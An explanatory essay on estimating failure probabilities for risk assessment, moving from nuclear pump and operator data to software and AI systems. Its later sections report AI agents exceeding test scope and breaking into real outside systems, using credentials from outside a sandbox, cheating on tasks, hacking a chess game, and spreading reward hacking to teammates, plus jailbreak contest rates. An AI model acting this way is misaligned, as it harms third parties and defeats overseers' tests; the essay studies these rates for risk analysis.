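Adding the failure rates of the parts gives a rate for the whole circuit board, so an engineer can estimate it before anyone has built the board. Critics object that these predictions often differ widely from failure rates in the field. They point out that manufacturing has changed since the tables were compiled, and that a sum over parts leaves out the many failures caused by design errors, poor assembly or software. Supporters mostly defend the handbook as a way to compare designs, which is of limited use in a PRA because a PRA needs the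 absolute rate.

### What an average leaves out

In *Operating Experience Data Analysis for U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, Ma notes that plant owners widely use the NRC's averages as generic inputs to their own risk assessments. The averages are a sensible starting point, and Ma and colleagues advise analysts to check that a plant's own record is consistent with them before combining the two. But the averages depend on the machines, reporting habits and maintenance crews at the plants that supplied the data.

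The 2020 update still takes its figures for relays, sensors and other parts of the reactor protection system from studies that used data from the late 1980s and early 1990s. Those figures are of doubtful value for a plant that has replaced this equipment with digital controls, which can fail in other ways.

Reporting has been uneven too. Of the 303 failures in 1972, 44 came from the Monticello plant in Minnesota and three from Haddam Neck in Connecticut. The two plants may have differed in reliability or in how much equipment they had, but the gap could also reflect how readily each plant filed reports. Reporting is more systematic now, though the data are still disputed. In 2020 the owners of pressurized water reactors sent the NRC a list of objections, and the agency accepted some and changed its analysis. Owners of boiling water reactors did their own review, which the NRC made public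 in December 2025 with *Release of BWROG TP20-3-143r2, Review of BWR Component Reliability Data Issues*.

Maintenance affects every figure in the tables. A diesel generator's 0.0022 chance of failing to start applies to one that a crew regularly tests and repairs, and a neglected one of the same model could fail much more often. But testing and maintenance also take the generator out of service. Ma and colleagues estimate that this happens 1.5% of the time, about seven times the probability of a failure to start. PRAs count the two separately, so an analyst who took only the failure probability from the database would miss the larger contribution to unavailability.

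There is still almost no record of some failures that matter greatly in an accident. Large leaks are so rare that the 2020 update estimates their rate by multiplying the rate of small leaks by a fixed ratio, 0.07 for leaks out of pumps and valves. The safety valves on the cooling system of a pressurized water reactor have to open if the pressure rises too far and then close again, since a valve that sticks open lets the coolant escape. For these valves, Ma and colleagues use only real demands, because tests may not represent how a valve behaves in place. They found four such demands between 1988 and 2020, and in two of them the valve failed to close. Their estimate is still only 4% per demand, because the published parameters imply that they started from about 0.9% and gave that figure as much weight as about 56 earlier demands would have.

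## When one unit's record is evidence about another

When an analyst applies an industry average failure rate to one plant, most of the failures in that average happened at other plants. The analyst has judged that those failures are evidence about this plant's machines. The statistical concept of exchangeability is the easiest way to examine that judgment.

### Alike enough to predict from

Units are exchangeable if they are alike enough that the order or labels of their records don't affect one's predictions. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti set out the idea in *Foresight* (1937). Suppose a pump has failed on two of its last ten demands. The demands are exchangeable for an analyst who would make the same prediction for the eleventh whichever two had failed. They are not exchangeable if failures on the last two would worry the analyst more because they suggest wear.

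Exchangeable units need not be identical. Suppose one of five plants has a badly made pump and nobody knows which. The pumps differ, but the analyst has no reason to predict more failures at one plant than at another. If the analyst then learns that plant D bought its pump from a different manufacturer, the pumps are no longer exchangeable.

Demands need not be independent. If they were, and the analyst already knew the failure probability, ten failures in a row would not change the prediction for the eleventh demand. Past demands are informative about later ones because they all share a failure probability that the analyst does not know. An analyst who starts out thinking every value of that probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely gives the first demand a 1/2 chance of failing. If it fails, the chance for the second rises to 2/3.

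De Finetti proved that the two ideas fit together. If an analyst judges an unlimited series of demands to be exchangeable, the probability they give to any particular record with k failures in n demands must have the form

P = ∫ θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k) dF(θ), for θ from 0 to 1

This is the probability you get by drawing a failure probability θ once from a distribution F, then letting each demand fail independently with probability θ. The beta distributions that reactor analysts use are one choice of F. The theorem justifies the usual calculation once someone has judged the cases alike, but it can't show that the judgment is correct.

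### Letting plants differ

An analyst with failure records from several plants could pool them all or use each plant's record alone. Pooling ignores real differences between plants, and a single plant's record is often too short. Stan Kaplan described a compromise in *On a "Two-Stage" Bayesian Procedure for Determining Failure Rates* (1983). In the first stage, the analyst uses the records of other plants to estimate how the failure rate varies across the industry. In the second, the analyst updates that distribution with the record of the plant in question. The method treats plants as exchangeable, and it treats demands as exchangeable within a plant but not across plants.

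In an invented example, five plants each have 100 demands, and their failure counts vary somewhat more than chance would produce if every plant had the same 2% failure probability. The extra variation is roughly what would result if the plants' failure probabilities followed a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 98. That distribution has a mean of 2% and carries as much weight as 100 demands, so the two-stage estimate for a plant with x failures is (2 + x)/200.

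| Plant | Failures in 100 demands | Own record only | All plants pooled | Two-stage estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0% | 2% | 1.0% |
| B | 1 | 1% | 2% | 1.5% |
| C | 1 | 1% | 2% | 1.5% |
| D | 3 | 3% | 2% | 2.5% |
| E | 5 | 5% | 2% | 3.5% |
| F (new) | no record | none | 2% | 2.0% |

For simplicity, the table uses one industry distribution for every plant. Kaplan's procedure instead derives a separate distribution for each plant from the other plants' records, so that no plant's own record counts twice.

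For the new plant F, pooling all 500 demands gives a 90% range of about 1.2% to 3.2%. The two-stage method gives a wider range, 0.4% to 4.7%, because F might turn out to be like A or like E. If the five plants ran a hundred times as many demands and failed in the same proportions, the pooled range would become very narrow, but the two-stage range for F would not narrow at all. Only records from more plants can improve the estimate of how much plants differ. Because that estimate rests on just five plants, a full calculation would widen F's range further.

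### Inherited reliability

The analyst can give Plant F a range only by regarding it as another plant of the same kind. John Downer, who studies how experts come to trust dangerous technologies, argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that when a truly new design must be extremely reliable, analysts cannot infer its reliability from the records of other designs.

His main case is the jet airliner. Regulators expect a failure that would destroy the aircraft to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, confirming that rate by testing would take three billion hours without such a failure. Engineers instead test parts and calculate the rate, but each test depends on a judgment that it resembles real service in the ways that matter. When engineers fire dead birds into a running engine, for example, somebody has to decide how many birds to use and how heavy. A small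 mistake in such a judgment hardly matters for a part that may fail once in a thousand hours, but at one in a billion, a rare circumstance that nobody thought to test can account for most of the risk.

Yet airliners have flown enough hours to show that they are extraordinarily reliable. Downer argues that this is because manufacturers change their designs slowly, airlines fly many aircraft of each design, and investigators learn from failures. In 1988 part of the roof of an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 tore off in flight, after small fatigue cracks had joined up in a way the designers had not expected. The lesson applied to other aging jets of similar construction. On this account, people can trust the analysis of a new airliner mainly because it resembles earlier ones. The analysis of a radically different aircraft would lack most of that support, however careful it was. Reactor analyses have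 less of this support than airliner analyses, because there are far fewer reactors and serious accidents are too rare to teach engineers much.

PRA practitioners rightly point out that few new plants are new in every part. A new reactor contains pumps and circuit breakers of familiar types, and an analyst can judge these exchangeable with older ones even if the whole plant has no precedent. For an unfamiliar part, the analyst can widen the uncertainty range for its failure rate. Regulators also have to decide whether to license the plant, with or without a long record. George Apostolakis, a nuclear engineer who later served on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, argued in *How Useful Is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2004) that regulators should use the results alongside traditional safety margins and engineering judgment, never as the sole basis for a decision. An analyst can find a weak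 shared valve even if the study's estimate of total accident frequency is wrong by a factor of ten.

This strongly supports doing the analysis but gives less support to the total frequency, because familiar parts can interact in unfamiliar ways. Even a close resemblance to an older design can mislead. The Boeing 737 MAX came from a family with 50 years of service. That record was good evidence about most of the aircraft but almost none about its new flight-control software, which contributed to two crashes within five months, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

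### Many runs of one AI model

After training, an AI model is a fixed set of numbers, and every copy is identical. It does not wear out. One run (a single attempt at a task) does not affect the next unless the operator gives the model a memory. Runs still differ because a model's output is usually partly random. If the tasks come from a fixed operational profile, meaning a fixed mix of inputs and conditions, the runs are close to exchangeable, probably closer than the demands on any pump.

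One such set of runs comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. It asked Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organizations. With the Jeffreys prior that reactor analysts use, this gives a probability of about 22% per run, with a 90% range of 12% to 32%. That estimate is for this task with internet access, which the testers had deliberately allowed, and without the safeguards against cyber misuse that come with Anthropic's general releases.

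A failure rate that mixes different conditions depends heavily on which conditions are included. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two searches for cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The first covered about 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cases, or one in 47,000. After a fourth case turned up, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as severe, which gives a rate of one in 120 million, over 2,500 times lower. All four cases came from one partner's cybersecurity tests, in which the instructions described a simulation but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet. Neither rate is much use for predicting what will happen the next time someone makes that mistake.

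New instructions can also change the rate. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) reports on 22 models that attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks. Cheating, such as looking up a published solution, fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions forbade it and threatened consequences, but four of the models cheated more after a warning. An analyst therefore can't correct for new instructions by applying the same factor to every model.

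Runs of AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) also affect one another when the agents can read each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A long, clean record from agents working alone is therefore poor evidence of how the same model will behave in a team.

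### From one version or developer to another

A new version of an AI model may keep its predecessor's name and still behave very differently. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports results from a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for testing. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. An estimate for Mythos 5.2 based on the Mythos 5 rate would have been too high by a factor of almost 13.

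If an analyst judged these three models exchangeable with the next one Anthropic releases, each of the four would be equally likely to have the highest rate and equally likely to have the lowest. The chance that the next model's rate falls between 3.1% and 39% would therefore be only one half.

In practice the analyst knows the order of release, and might expect the next model to stay near 3%. That is a judgment about Anthropic's training methods, and the history of other updates gives it limited support. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes the model's testing, rated the risk from misaligned behavior as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Behavior had earlier worsened sharply between two models from OpenAI, another American developer. Ward (2026), in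 *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, describes an experiment in which models had to beat a chess program too strong for them. The o1-preview model tried to hack the game in 36% of 123 runs, while the later o3 hacked it in 88%.

Differences between developers are larger still. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. The table combines figures from the tracker with more of its results reported in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Each figure is the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

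| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

Chance cannot explain a spread from 0.8% to 62.8%, but it may explain some of the smaller gaps. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which nearly reaches the figure for Gemini 4 Neon.

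If the next model to appear were exchangeable with all 20 models, it would have a 19 in 21 chance, about 90%, of falling between those extremes. But OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates, so knowing the next model's developer should change the prediction. Sorting models by developer helps only partly, because the rates of Google's three models in the table differ by a factor of almost eight, and each developer has too few models for a good estimate of its spread.

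The measurement can also change between versions. UK AISI used an automated monitor to find cheating, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. If a new version cheats in ways that are harder to detect, its measured rate can fall even though it cheats as much or more.

### Wide ranges and changing populations

A defender of PRA could rightly object that many ranges in the Reactor Safety Study were about as wide as the 80-fold gap between the highest and lowest cheating rates. A wide range for one input does not by itself make the result useless.

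The more serious difficulty is that AI versions do not come from a stable population. The ranges that the NRC used in 1975 made sense because the next pump a plant bought would be much like the pumps in the records. Even the apparent 14-fold drop in diesel generators' failures to start took decades, while the sandbox rate for Mythos fell by nearly as large a factor in five months. When Ma and colleagues pool 15 years of data, they can assume that a pump from 2006 is still informative about one in 2020, but nobody could reasonably assume that about AI models.

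Developers also change the population deliberately. If a test reveals cheating, the developer can train the next version to cheat less, or hold back a version that does badly. Released versions are therefore not random draws from a fixed process.

An analyst could try applying Kaplan's method to updates instead of plants, assuming that the effect of the next update is exchangeable with the effects of earlier ones. From Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, the cheating rate fell by a factor of 3.4. From o1-preview to o3, the hacking rate in the chess experiment rose by a factor of about 2.4, although the figures for the two models do not count quite the same thing. A few ratios like these, from different tests and developers, would give a very wide range for the next update. That range would reflect the uncertainty better than carrying the old rate forward, but it would still be based on the assumption that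 the next training method is no more unusual than the last few.

An analyst could also use the worst observed rate, which is sometimes sensible. But a safeguard that failed 63% of the time would stop only 37% of the accidents it was meant to prevent, so an analyst who always assumed the worst would see little benefit from including the safeguard.

### What an update does to earlier tests

Anthropic replaced its top model twice in 153 days in 2026. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 is dated June 9, Mythos 5.1 came out after it, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on November 9.

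An AI model's short time in service matters less than a pump's would, because testers can run the model thousands of times in a day. In a contest that Gray Swan held from November 16 to 27, 2026, people sent 5.7 million messages to try to make models misbehave and succeeded 157,308 times. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least, so the average of 2.8% is a poor guide to either. For failures that a test can provoke, a developer can replace most of the old evidence by running the tests again.

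An analyst estimating the failure rate of a new version with few runs has to decide how much weight to give the old version's record. In a hypothetical example, the old version failed in 30 of 1,000 runs and the new version has had no failures in 100. With the Jeffreys prior, counting the old runs in full gives an estimate of 2.8% for the new version. Counting each old run as a tenth of a run gives 1.7%, and ignoring them gives 0.5%. The choice of weight changes the estimate more than fivefold, and the analyst can't determine the right weight from these runs alone.

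Developers and outside testers currently make this decision by judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card, says Anthropic assesses risk by gathering data and then going by "vibes", but thinks the decisions are usually good. Even a test of the new version can involve such a judgment. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, dated its observations of Mythos 5.2's research abilities to September 23, 47 days before the release. It had tested an early snapshot, so its results apply to the released model only if later changes made little difference.

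Failures that come to light slowly are harder to deal with. One of the four break-ins that Anthropic found involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and happened in January 2026, but the company did not identify it until August. By then it had released at least two later Opus models, since its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, dated July 24, describes that model as an upgrade to Opus 4.8. An airline investigator who takes seven months to explain a failure can usually apply the lesson to aircraft of the same design that are still flying. Lessons about an older AI model can also stay somewhat useful, because developers do not always retire it. For example, Anthropic has Opus 4.8 answer cybersecurity requests that are blocked by the filters on Fable 5.2, the more restricted release of Mythos 5.2.

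## Human errors and software faults as failure probabilities

A pump's failure rate has a physical basis, because seals wear, shafts crack, and pumps of one type tend to deteriorate in similar ways. A reactor's fault trees also include operators and software, which don't wear out like this. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for NRC staff, point out that people, unlike machines, have bad days. People make more mistakes when they are tired, frightened or looking at a confusing panel. Given the same input and stored data, a program does the same thing in its twentieth year as on its first day.

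Whether an operator or a program fails depends on the situation, so a record from one situation can be weak evidence about another. Analysts still need a failure probability for both operators and programs, because leaving them out of a fault tree amounts to assuming that they never fail.

### Borrowed data on operators

Human reliability analysis is the part of a PRA that estimates how often people will make particular errors. Rasmussen's team needed hundreds of such estimates and had almost no records from nuclear plants. According to the NRC, the team took figures from British and Danish nuclear agencies, a British chemical company, and the production and testing of American nuclear weapons. Most of the European figures were judgments by technical staff. A few came from direct experience, such as the British finding that workers left large manual valves in the wrong position after about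 one non-routine operation in 100.

No one had ever seen a crew respond to a large pipe break, so the team used two military studies. In one, bomber crews who had survived emergencies in flight reported that 16% of their critical actions had made things worse or not helped. In the other, army recruits believed mortar shells were falling closer and closer to their post, and up to a third of them fled instead of doing the task that would have stopped the shelling. The team settled on an average error rate of 0.2 to 0.3 under such stress. It put the rate at 0.9 five minutes after a large break, 0.1 after half an hour and 0.01 after several hours.

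The analysts thought these figures were cautious, because a control room might be less frightening than a mortar attack. They also interviewed operators, who understood normal operation very well but were not always sure where to find the switches they would need in an emergency. The interviews are better evidence about reactor crews than the behavior of army recruits, but they don't provide a probability of error.

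### One step of an emergency procedure

The team used an early form of the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and others had developed at Sandia National Laboratories. Swain and Henry Guttmann set out the mature version in Sandia's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983). An analyst divides a task into steps, looks up a nominal error probability for each, and multiplies it by a factor between 1 and 10 for stress, type of task and experience. The analyst then adjusts for dependence on earlier errors and adds up the probabilities of the paths that lead to failure.

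Analysts do much of the work before they calculate any probabilities. Under a companion guide that the NRC published in 1983, they walk through the procedure with an operator. In the guide's example, they learn that "verify" at this plant means to check a valve and correct it if necessary, and that the operators treat a long series of valve movements as a single task. According to the guide, most error probabilities in nuclear plants are around one in 1,000.

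The 1975 study works through one example in full. About 20 to 30 minutes after a large pipe break, the tank that supplies the emergency pumps runs low. Operators must then open two valves so that the pumps draw instead on water collected at the bottom of the containment building.

The team first estimated the chance that nobody would act. It assumed three people in the control room, each with a 0.1 chance of failing to notice that action was needed, which gives 0.1³ = 0.001. The team lowered this to 0.0001 because a falling meter would provide another cue. An alarm would then sound, and the team estimated the chance that all three would fail to respond within two minutes at 0.001. Multiplying 0.0001 by 0.001 gives 10^-7, so the team dropped this path as negligible. It was somewhat uneasy about doing so, because most specialists distrusted any human error rate below 10^-5 for all but the simplest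 acts.

The more likely mistake was to operate the wrong switches, to which the team gave a probability of 0.01. It judged that three-quarters of such mistakes would involve the neighboring pair, which had similar numbers and labels. The next part of the procedure calls for that same pair about two minutes later, so the operator would have a 0.9 chance of noticing the error. The result is

0.01 × 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.00075

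which the team rounded to 0.001.

The published sum leaves out the other quarter of the wrong choices. If nobody caught those, they would add 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, more than three times the figure the team calculated. The team argued that only the order of magnitude mattered, but this omission could change the answer by nearly a factor of ten.

### When one error makes another likely

Multiplying the three 0.1 probabilities together also assumes that the three people miss the problem independently, although they share a room, a supervisor and the same alarming situation. The 1975 team allowed for dependence elsewhere. For example, it assumed that a technician who set one amplifier to the wrong level had a 0.1 chance of making the same mistake on the second, and would then be certain to repeat it on the third.

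THERP has five levels of dependence. Kelly and Boring's course materials give the formulas, where N is the probability of the second error on its own. The table applies them to two errors that each have a probability of 0.01.

| Dependence | Probability of the second error after the first | With N = 0.01 | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
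| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Choosing "high" dependence instead of "zero" therefore raises the joint probability 50-fold. With high dependence among the three people in the control room, the chance that all of them miss the need to act rises from 0.001 to 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.55, or 0.03. If high dependence applies both before and after the alarm, the path that the team dropped has a probability of about 10^-4 instead of 10^-7. That is still smaller than the chance of using the wrong switches, so the team's conclusion still holds here, but it was based on a number that was probably far too low.

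SPAR-H, a simplified descendant of THERP, starts from an error probability of 0.01 for diagnosing a problem and 0.001 for carrying out an action. The analyst multiplies this by factors for eight influences, including time, stress, training and procedures. Kelly and Boring give the example of a crew trying to restore a lost supply of cooling water. Barely adequate time multiplies the 0.001 by 10, high stress by 2 and high complexity by 5, which gives 0.1. When three or more factors are adverse, SPAR-H applies a correction that keeps the result below 1, which here lowers it to 0.09.

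### Predictions and real crews

By 2009 there were more than 40 methods of human reliability analysis. According to *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study*, that study differed from earlier tests by comparing methods with data instead of with one another. Working crews faced simulated accidents at the Halden laboratory in Norway, while separate teams of analysts predicted how the crews would do. The NRC says an independent group then compared the predictions with the results for nine actions after a burst steam generator tube and four after a loss of feedwater, the water supply to the steam generators.

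Fourteen crews took part in the burst-tube scenarios. In the simpler version, one crew failed to isolate the damaged steam generator in time. In a harder version, where another fault hid the usual signs of radiation, seven failed. The crews' training was the same in both, so the additional failures were due to the situation.

The predictions for a single action often differed by a factor of ten or more, and analysts could disagree even when they used the same method. A follow-up study in the United States gave each method to several teams and found the same problem. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* attributes the disagreement to unclear guidance, which leaves analysts to choose their own approach. In 1975 the two specialists had always agreed to the nearest power of ten, but they had worked on the same project from the same descriptions and photographs.

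Simulators can test only the larger probabilities. If none of 14 crews fails at a task, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is 19%. Confirming a typical value of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 crews without a failure. The Halden results are therefore good evidence about which situations confuse people and how much analysts disagree, but they cannot show whether the small probabilities in a PRA are right.

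For its newer method, IDHEAS, the NRC has collected error data from plants, simulators, laboratory experiments and other industries, along with expert judgment. Estimates of human error can still be the weakest input. In *Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Bui, Khalid and colleagues (2026) simulated fatigue cracks in a type of part used in two diesel generators. They used IDHEAS to estimate the probabilities of the maintenance crew's errors, and the probability of an imperfect repair contributed far more to the uncertainty than the physics of the cracks.

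### Does a program have a failure rate?

In 1986 a technician in Texas was preparing a cancer patient's treatment on the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine. She typed X for x-rays by mistake, then changed it to E for electrons. The machine delivered about 25,000 rads instead of 200, and the patient later died. Kelly and Boring use the case as an exercise in estimating operator error, but *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), by Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, traced the fatal overdose to a software fault. The fault took effect only when someone edited the settings within about eight seconds, and new operators typed too slowly to trigger it.

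The manufacturer had drawn up a fault tree in 1983. It gave the event "computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10^-9, without justification. Its stated assumptions excluded any remaining software errors, so the number apparently covered only failures of the computer's hardware.

Some engineers think no number for the software would have been meaningful. A design fault is present in every copy, and the program either always fails on a particular input or never does, so there is no random process for a rate to describe. Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that reliability is also the wrong thing to measure, because software can do exactly what its specification requires and still cause an accident. The software on the Mars Polar Lander, for instance, probably registered a jolt from the unfolding legs as a touchdown and shut off the engines too early.

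The usual reply is that the program may be fixed but the demands on it are not. Let F be the set of inputs on which it fails, and P(x) the chance that the next demand is input x. Its probability of failure on demand is then

p = Σ P(x), for every x in F

Suppose a reactor's shutdown program fails only when two sensors disagree in a certain way, and that this happens in one demand out of 5,000. Then p is 0.0002. If the plant installs noisier sensors and the disagreement occurs in one demand out of 50, p rises to 0.02, even though the code is the same. The same definition applies to any fixed program, including a trained AI model.

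A panel of specialists convened by Brookhaven National Laboratory in 2009 accepted this view. They agreed that software failure is basically deterministic, but that people know too little about the faults and inputs to predict it, and so may treat it as random. Pump failure is arguably similar, because it would also look deterministic to someone who could see every crack.

This reply seems right about what the probability means, but it makes the operational profile part of the definition. On the Therac-25, the failure probability rose as technicians learned to type faster. The faults that survive testing also tend to be ones that only unusual inputs trigger, and analysts know least about how often those inputs occur. Leveson's objection is harder to answer. Testers who check a program only against its specification will count the Mars lander's behavior as a success, so testers need to define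 failure by what happens to the spacecraft or the plant.

### The limits of testing

Testing can support modest reliability claims if testers can draw demands from a realistic profile. By the rule of three, showing a failure probability below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 demands without a failure. At one simulated demand a minute, that test takes about three weeks. If the program fails, the programmers correct it, and on a strict view the count starts again because the corrected program is a new one.

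Aircraft controls work continuously and have to meet the much stricter target that Downer discusses, about 10^-9 failures per hour. Ricky Butler and George Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing against this target would take three billion hours, which is 342,000 years on one computer or 34 years on 10,000 computers running side by side. They concluded that no practical amount of testing could establish failure rates below about 10^-7 per hour.

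They also examined two ways around the problem. One is to extrapolate from the falling number of faults found during debugging, but no one can feasibly check the extrapolation at such low failure rates. The other is to run several independently written programs and multiply their failure probabilities. This assumes that the programs fail independently, but experiments have found that they often fail on the same inputs.

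Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion from Bayes' rule in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose an analyst begins with no preference among possible failure rates, and the program then runs for T hours without failing. The chance that it survives another t hours is

T / (T + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is only one half, and the chance of a million more is about one in 1,000. An analyst can start from a more favorable prior. In the gamma distribution used for pumps, with α = 1, the expected failure rate after T hours without a failure is 1/(β + T). If this rate is to be 10^-9 per hour after 10,000 hours of testing, β must be 999,990,000 hours, so almost all of the confidence comes from the prior.

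Prior confidence can have good grounds, such as a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification or a long record from a similar program. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could justify a figure like 10^-9, because nobody had measured how well it predicts failure rates that low. A fleet in service can eventually accumulate enough flight hours to test such a figure, but passengers rely on the software in the meantime.

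### Digital controls in reactors

Nuclear regulators have mostly avoided depending on failure probabilities for software. An international standard for nuclear control systems, IEC 61226, suggests that no one should claim a single system fails less often than about once in 10,000 demands, which is roughly the lowest rate that testing can demonstrate. Since 1993 the NRC has expected applicants to consider a software fault that disables every copy of a digital safety system at once, and to show that the plant could cope by other means. In 2023 the commissioners agreed to let applicants use risk estimates to justify alternatives, which makes a trustworthy failure probability more useful than before.

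The NRC therefore sponsored a study of whether operating records could supply one. Liu, Ma and Lane (2026) summarize the work in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*. The full report, NUREG/CR-7313, was still under NRC review when they wrote.

The researchers searched two sets of records. The first was the reports that plants must send the NRC about significant events. A keyword search picked out 206 of the 1,580 reports from 2016 to 2023, and the researchers read those and confirmed 43 as digital failures. Hardware was at fault in 23 and software in 20. Digital failures caused 19 unexpected reactor shutdowns, or 5.6% of all such shutdowns in the period.

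The second set came from the nuclear industry's own database, which includes less serious events. The researchers kept 636 possible digital failures out of 2,104 candidates from 1997 to 2023. Hardware contributed to 489 and software to 178, with 31 counted in both. More than half of the 636 involved radiation monitors or the plant's process computer, which often have little effect on whether the core melts. The cause was unknown for 89% of the hardware failures and 61% of the software failures.

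These counts are larger than many in the NRC's tables for pumps and diesel generators, but the records lack a reliable denominator for calculating a failure rate. They do not consistently identify the device that failed, or show how many such devices the plants had, how long they ran or how many demands they met. The 178 software failures over the 27 years would mean a rate of 7.5 × 10^-7 per hour if plants had 1,000 comparable devices, and one-twentieth of that if they had 20,000.

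Liu and colleagues conclude that the records can help analysts decide which kinds of digital failure to include in a fault tree, but are not yet sufficient for routine estimates of their frequency. They recommend that plants report device types, operating hours, demands and causes more fully, which would bring the data on digital hardware closer to the standard of the pump data. Software failure rates would still be harder to estimate, because a plant usually corrects a fault when it finds one, so its past failures come from a program it no longer runs.

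## Which parts of an AI system can have a measured failure rate

Unlike the records of software failures, the pump records include reliable counts of both failures and demands. Engineers also agree on what belongs to a pump, and they know what its failure does to the cooling of the core. A part of an AI system would have to pass the same four tests before an analyst could use its failure rate in a fault tree:

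1. It has a boundary, so that two analysts would agree on which failures belong to it.
2. Somebody can recognize a failure when it happens.
3. Testers can count its demands or hours of service, and those demands resemble the operational profile.
4. Analysts know how its failure contributes to the accident.

The table applies the tests to seven candidates.

| Candidate | Boundary | Recognizable failure | Countable demands | Link to a severe accident |
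|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | Clear | Usually | Yes | Weak |
| Input or output filter | Clear | Yes, given labeled examples | Yes | Clear |
| Human reviewer | Clear | Yes, with planted cases | Yes | Clear |
| Narrow learned controller | Clear | Yes, against a tolerance | Yes | Clear |
| Trained refusal | The whole model | Yes, given a reliable judge | Yes, for fixed requests | Clear |
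| Agent completing a task | The model and its tools | Yes, if the task has a checkable result | Yes | Depends on the task |
| Learned feature inside the network | Disputed | No agreed definition | Yes | Mostly unknown |

### Hardware, filters and reviewers

Computer chips are the parts of an AI system most like pumps. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3 model on 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs). Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and GPU memory caused 72. That is 220 failures in 21.2 million GPU-hours, or 1.0 × 10^-5 per hour. The rate for a standby pump after its first hour of running is slightly lower, at 8.1 × 10^-6 per hour.

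But a failed chip usually stops the computation, and a stopped model cannot help anyone build a weapon. Chip failures matter more when the chip runs a safeguard. If a filter crashes, the surrounding software can block all traffic or let it through unchecked, and that design choice probably affects the risk more than the chip's failure rate. Some chips also give wrong results without any error message. Meta attributed six interruptions to such errors, but it could count only the ones somebody noticed.

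A filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that screens the user's request or the main model's answer. It can miss harmful text or flag harmless text, and testers can measure both error rates if people have already labeled the test examples. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic tested a pair of input and output filters on 10,000 machine-written prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The filters cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. With so many prompts, chance would shift the 4.4% by only a few tenths of a point. A much larger uncertainty is whether real attackers write similar prompts.

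False alarms limit how strict a filter can be. Suppose ten in every million requests are harmful, and a filter misses 4.4% of those and wrongly flags 0.38% of the rest. In every million requests, it will flag about ten harmful ones and 3,800 harmless ones, so a human reviewer checking them will see about 400 harmless requests for each harmful one.

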